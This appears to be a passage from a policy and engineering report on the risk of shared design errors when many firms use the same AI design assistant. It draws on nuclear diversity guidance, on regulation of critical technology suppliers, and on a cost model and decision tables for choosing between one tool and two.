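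In *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), Preckshot has an engineer divide the system into blocks, with boundaries chosen so that a failure inside one block should not spread to another. The engineer then assumes that a block and its identical copies all fail, and checks whether the remaining equipment can cope with each accident on the plant's list. For events likely to happen during the plant's life, any radiation release must stay within a tenth of the regulatory dose limit. The engineer doesn't have to guess which software error caused the failure, and Preckshot considers it impossible to list all such errors. The method therefore suits systems designed with AI assistants, whose errors are hard to predict.

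Preckshot also distinguishes six kinds of diversity. The table applies them to a vessel whose controller opens a relief valve when the pressure stays high.

| Kind of diversity | What differs | Example for the pressure vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The people | One engineer writes the requirements and another writes the tests |
| Design | The approach to the same problem | An analogue circuit backs up the digital controller |
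| Software | The program | Two assistants write separate control programs |
| Functional | The physical action | A second system cuts off the heat instead of opening the valve |
| Signal | The measurement | The second system reads temperature instead of pressure |
| Equipment | The hardware | The two systems run on different types of processor |

Buying a second design assistant adds mainly software diversity, and Preckshot doubts how much that achieves because separate programmers too often make similar mistakes. Functional and signal diversity are safer choices. For example, a misreading of the rule about pressure cannot disable a device that reads temperature and cuts off the heat. Preckshot also warns that different manufacturers do not guarantee different equipment, since two suppliers may put their own labels on the same circuit board.

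The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers, covers software and the logic that engineers write in hardware description languages, such as for the FPGAs in a plant's control system. Under the NRC's 1993 policy, an applicant had to provide a different means of protection whenever a shared failure could disable a safety function. The guidance reflects a 2023 policy that lets an applicant show instead that other measures are adequate or that the failure adds little risk. Reviewers expect a more rigorous analysis of the system that shuts down the reactor than of the chiller that cools the control room. Operators still normally need separate displays and manual controls for the most critical functions.

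Two of the criteria bear directly on design assistants. If an applicant argues that diversity inside a digital system rules out a shared failure, the diverse parts must not share engineering tools whose failure could affect more than one of them. On a literal reading, two protection channels designed by the same AI assistant would have difficulty meeting that condition. Testing can also rule out a shared failure, but only if it covers every combination and sequence of inputs. A circuit with 32 on-off inputs and no memory has 4.3 billion input combinations, which a fast tester could run in under a minute. If the output depends on the inputs from the last four clock cycles, there are 2¹²⁸ sequences, too many for any computer to run.

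The nuclear approach is expensive because a plant must design, approve and maintain the second system for decades. Extra equipment can also act when it shouldn't, which the NRC tells its reviewers to consider. There is little evidence on how much diversity is enough. One published method scores a system's diversity numerically, but the NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that it should not be the only justification. The rules also treat each plant separately. If twenty plants install the same pair of systems, each plant can survive a flaw in one system, but all twenty may have to shut down for the repair.

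### Supervising the suppliers themselves

Financial regulators in the EU supervise some technology suppliers directly. They chose the 19 companies on their list by starting from registers in which every financial firm records its contracts for technology services, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Those registers come close to the industry-wide dependency map that chip design lacks. A regulator of cars or power grids could ask the makers of safety-related chips for a similar register that also records the model version. Designated suppliers in the EU face annual risk analyses and on-site inspections, as PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* explains, and about 30 supervisors were to begin the work in 2026.

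In July 2026 Britain designated its first critical third parties, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Tech Monitor). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other firms, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a stand-alone AI laboratory, although a parliamentary committee had urged the government to designate critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (CoinGeek, *UK AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems*). The gap matters because a survey by British regulators found outside suppliers' AI in 53% of financial firms' high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems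 at UK financial firms*).

These regimes would help most against outages and sudden loss, because resilience tests check whether a service keeps running, not whether its answers are right. To cover shared design errors, a regulator would have to add duties to keep old versions available, tell customers about faults and test for repeated design errors. It would also have to decide who pays. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing the first suppliers (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)). Customers would still need to do their own checks, since financial firms in both regimes remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers.

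American proposals in 2026 have mostly targeted dangers other than shared design errors. In July, Claims Journal (2026) described plans for a watchdog to vet leading AI models, with test protocols covering areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind compared it to Finra, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers. ANCHOR-CI, a programme also from July, lets the head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA add individual companies to the critical-infrastructure sectors. A former CISA official told CyberScoop that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually be designated as critical infrastructure. Neither scheme was built to find shared design errors, but either could be extended to cover them.

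### When one well-tested tool is better than two

A second tool adds a licence fee and more work for engineers, who have to learn it, keep it up to date and move files between it and the first. It may also be worse than the first. The number of pairs of tools that must exchange files correctly grows quickly, from three with three tools to fifteen with six. eu-LISA notes that programming teams often use a patchwork of assistants, each of which has a different model and interprets the code differently, and that this can cause uneven quality and extra security problems.

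In the repair-queue model with one assistant, each of the twenty firms has a 2.5% yearly chance of a defect, including 1% from a flaw that reaches all of them. In the second case, ten firms switch to another assistant whose flaws are unrelated to the first's. The table ignores the small chance that, in the same year, each assistant has a flaw that reaches all its users.

| Firms repaired per month | Expected yearly loss with one tool | Expected yearly loss with two equally good tools | Defects the second tool can have, relative to the first, before splitting costs more |
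|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The same number |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.7 times as many |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 2.1 times as many |
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.40 | 2.4 times as many |

If the industry can repair every firm at once, splitting firms between two tools has no benefit, and a single tool is better if the second is at all weaker. If firms have to wait for repairs, a second tool can be worth using even if it has twice as many defects. But real tools share flaws, and if half of the industry-wide flaws in the bottom row are common to both assistants, the expected loss with two tools rises from 1.40 to 1.90, which halves the benefit of splitting.

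The best argument for standardisation is that a tool may have fewer defects when more customers use and test it. Suppose a tool with half the customers has twice the defects. Both assistants would then have twice the defects after the split, and two tools would cost more than one in every row (2.80 against 2.40 in the last). With one tool, there is also only one place to send a correction, and new staff probably know the tool already.

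That argument depends on customers noticing the faults. They usually notice a layout tool's errors, which show up in the next check, so firms lose little by standardising layout tools. They may not notice a misread requirement. Expected answers and protective functions are therefore the last things an industry should standardise. Inside a single firm, a second assistant is seldom the best use of money, since voting among different models achieved less than half the gain that independent errors would have given.

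### Three firms

A maker of consumer chips can mostly follow the argument for using one tool, because its products are cheap to replace and speed matters more to it than to the other two firms. A shared defect could still make it lose a selling season, so it should focus its effort on the parts of a chip that software cannot correct later.

The supplier of grid protection relays faces the greatest risk. A relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and tells a circuit breaker to open when something goes wrong. One short circuit can disturb many relays within the same second, so a shared flaw could cause many of them to fail at once, either by not opening their breakers or by opening them needlessly. Power companies often put two relays from different makers on an important line, but this precaution is weaker if both makers used the same assistant.

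A small design house that can afford only one tool has to rely on people's work for independence. A few days of an outside engineer's time on the specification and the expected results will probably help more than a second licence that nobody has time to learn.

| Decision | Consumer chips | Grid protection relays | Small design house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design assistant | One, the best tested | One for drafts and layout, none for the logic that trips the breaker | One |
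| Specification review | Power, security and standard interfaces | Every tripping rule, by two engineers separately | Every ambiguous sentence goes back to the customer in writing |
| Final check | Hand-written expected results for parts that software can't repair | Hand-written assertions and a separate reference model for all tripping logic | Public test suites, plus an outside engineer for the riskiest block |
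| Backup | An open model, tried once a year | A second relay that uses a different measurement, from a team with different tools | A frozen copy of an open model on rented computers |
| Model version | Frozen from the first circuit code to tape-out | Frozen for the whole project, with a working copy kept afterwards | Changed only between projects |
| Records | Automatic, kept for as long as the firm supports the chip | Kept for the relay's service life and shown to the power company on request | Stored with the design files and handed to the customer |
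| Work without the assistant | One block a year | The tripping logic, every time | One small block a year |
| Risk it accepts | A shared defect that an update or a replacement can fix | Slower and more expensive projects | Errors that the assistant and the public tests have in common |
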